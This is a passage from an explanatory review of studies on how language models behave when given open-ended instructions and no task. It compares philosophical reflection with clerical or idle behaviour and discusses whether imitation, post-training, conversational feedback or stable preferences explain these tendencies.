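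GPT-5 and o3 chose projects in all six of their runs, and Opus 4.1 chose philosophy in all three of its runs. Szeider used settings that make a model's output nearly the same each time, so some consistency was to be expected. The operator also influenced some runs. When Opus 4.1 made a doubtful connection with Gödel, the operator challenged it and the model turned to scientific theories.

In *Read and Ignore*, Kozachek and Srivastava (2026) found much less philosophy. They gave ten models access to folders of office records for a city budget, a hospital ward plan, a college course list or a river survey. The models could read and write files, run simple programs and choose to stop. In the open-ended runs, they received a single line such as "Do what you want." In 80% of these runs, the model wrote no file and continued until it ran out of turns or time.

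The models read the records in 97% of the open-ended runs, which Kozachek and Srivastava call idle, and often reread the same files. Only 6% of all turns, including those in runs with an explicit task, counted as philosophical or other reflection. In about a third of the open-ended runs, the model stated that it needed an instruction, though it had no means of asking for one.

The two studies also count differently. A model that thought about its existence for ten cycles counted as a philosopher in Szeider's study, but the office study would have counted a model as idle if it thought for 50 turns and wrote no file. But the gap between their results is too wide for this difference alone to explain.

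The models' abilities explain part of it. Szeider used the leading models of 2025, while most of the models in the office study were small or cheap. In one typical run, a Llama model with 8 billion weights spent 36 of its 50 turns listing directories. But Claude Sonnet 4 took part in both studies, and in the conversations described above:

| Setting | What Claude Sonnet 4 did | Source |
|---|---|---|
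| Asked what it would most like to discuss | Mentioned consciousness more than any other topic | Tagliabue and Dung |
| Talking to another copy of itself | Discussed mainly consciousness in 72% of conversations | Anthropic |
| Alone with a memory and an operator | Studied its own thinking twice and philosophised once | Szeider |
| Alone with office files | Typically read each file once, wrote a summary and stopped | Kozachek and Srivastava |

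The same model turned to philosophy in three settings and did clerical work in the fourth, an office where such work was available. Szeider's instructions were about the model's own existence, and when the model had only a notebook, it had nothing outside itself to examine.

Kozachek and Srivastava compared the offices with a nearly empty folder, using the same models and instructions. The models reflected even less there, in about two turns per run instead of three, so the files can't be the whole explanation either. A short instruction and a set of file commands may be enough to make a model behave like an office assistant, even if the folders are empty.

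### Where these tendencies come from

One explanation is that models imitate what people have written about AI. In fiction, a machine with nothing to do often wonders what it is, so a text predictor given an instruction addressed to an AI with no task would probably produce reflections on consciousness. Szeider thinks training on human text is the most plausible source of the agents' behavior. The experiments of Tice and colleagues, described earlier, showed that text about AI can change how a model acts. Imitation could also explain the free essays, since people who write about whatever they like often write about memory and the passing of time.

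But imitation doesn't easily explain why models from different companies behave differently. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models were presumably trained on many of the same stories about robots, yet in Szeider's study OpenAI's models built things and Opus 4.1 philosophised. Post-training is a more likely cause of that difference.

There is direct evidence of this for one topic. Anthropic studied Mythos Preview's statements of uncertainty about its experience using influence functions, a method for estimating which training examples contributed most to an output. This often led to material about uncertainty over consciousness that was written to shape Claude's character. Anthropic considers the model's attraction to the topic excessive and wants to avoid training it to make such statements. But Claude's constitution encourages the model to be curious about its own existence.

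Anthropic reports that it did not intentionally train Opus 4 for spiritual bliss. Wang and colleagues argue that companies had no obvious reason to train models to avoid tedious work or to choose abstract questions over practical ones, and they describe such preferences as emergent. But rewards in post-training can still produce a habit by accident, for example if the people or models that rate answers slightly overrate thoughtful prose. The habit may appear most clearly when no task requires something else.

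Conversation between copies can then exaggerate a mild tendency. If each reply were 10% more effusive than the message before it, the conversation would be about twice as effusive after seven turns and 17 times as effusive after 30. If each reply were 10% less effusive, almost no effusiveness would be left after 30 turns. These figures are invented, but they fit one of Anthropic's observations. When copies of Opus 4 could end their conversation, they did so after about seven turns. By then they had discussed consciousness and thanked each other, but they typically hadn't reached the spiritual stage. Feedback can explain the emoji, but not why consciousness came up in the first few turns, before there was much to amplify.

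A tendency may also have become a preference, meaning a stable disposition to choose one thing over another. The other explanations could still be true, because a person who acquired a taste for opera by imitating their parents can still be willing to pay for tickets. The best evidence for a preference is that Opus 4 kept visiting its favourite room when the others cost less or paid more. Philosophy didn't earn it coins, so it wasn't pursuing philosophy to get them, although a trained habit of discussing consciousness would produce the same behaviour.

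Consistent choices would also support this interpretation. A model that chooses A over B, B over C and then C over A has no clear order of preference. Wang and colleagues found fewer such cycles in more capable models (a correlation of −0.67 for the Quora questions), but the trend was weaker when they left out the models that leaned heavily towards one position. Sonnet 4's change of rooms also shows how easily a different incentive can override a preference.

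To separate these causes, researchers would need to test base models too. Wang and colleagues say they had no access to any, and none of the other studies in this section makes the comparison. A base model only continues text, so researchers could give it two openings, one in which a retired surveyor has a free afternoon and begins to write, and one in which an AI does the same.

If the base model wrote about consciousness only as the AI, the best explanation would be that it was imitating writing about AI. If it wrote contemplative essays in both roles, the tendency would come from human writing more generally. If it did neither but the finished assistant did, post-training would be responsible. Apertus would suit the experiment because anyone could search its published training data for the topics the model chose. The larger version would be the better candidate, because an 8-billion-weight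 Apertus wrote nothing but boilerplate in about half of its runs when Kozachek and Srivastava left it alone in an office.
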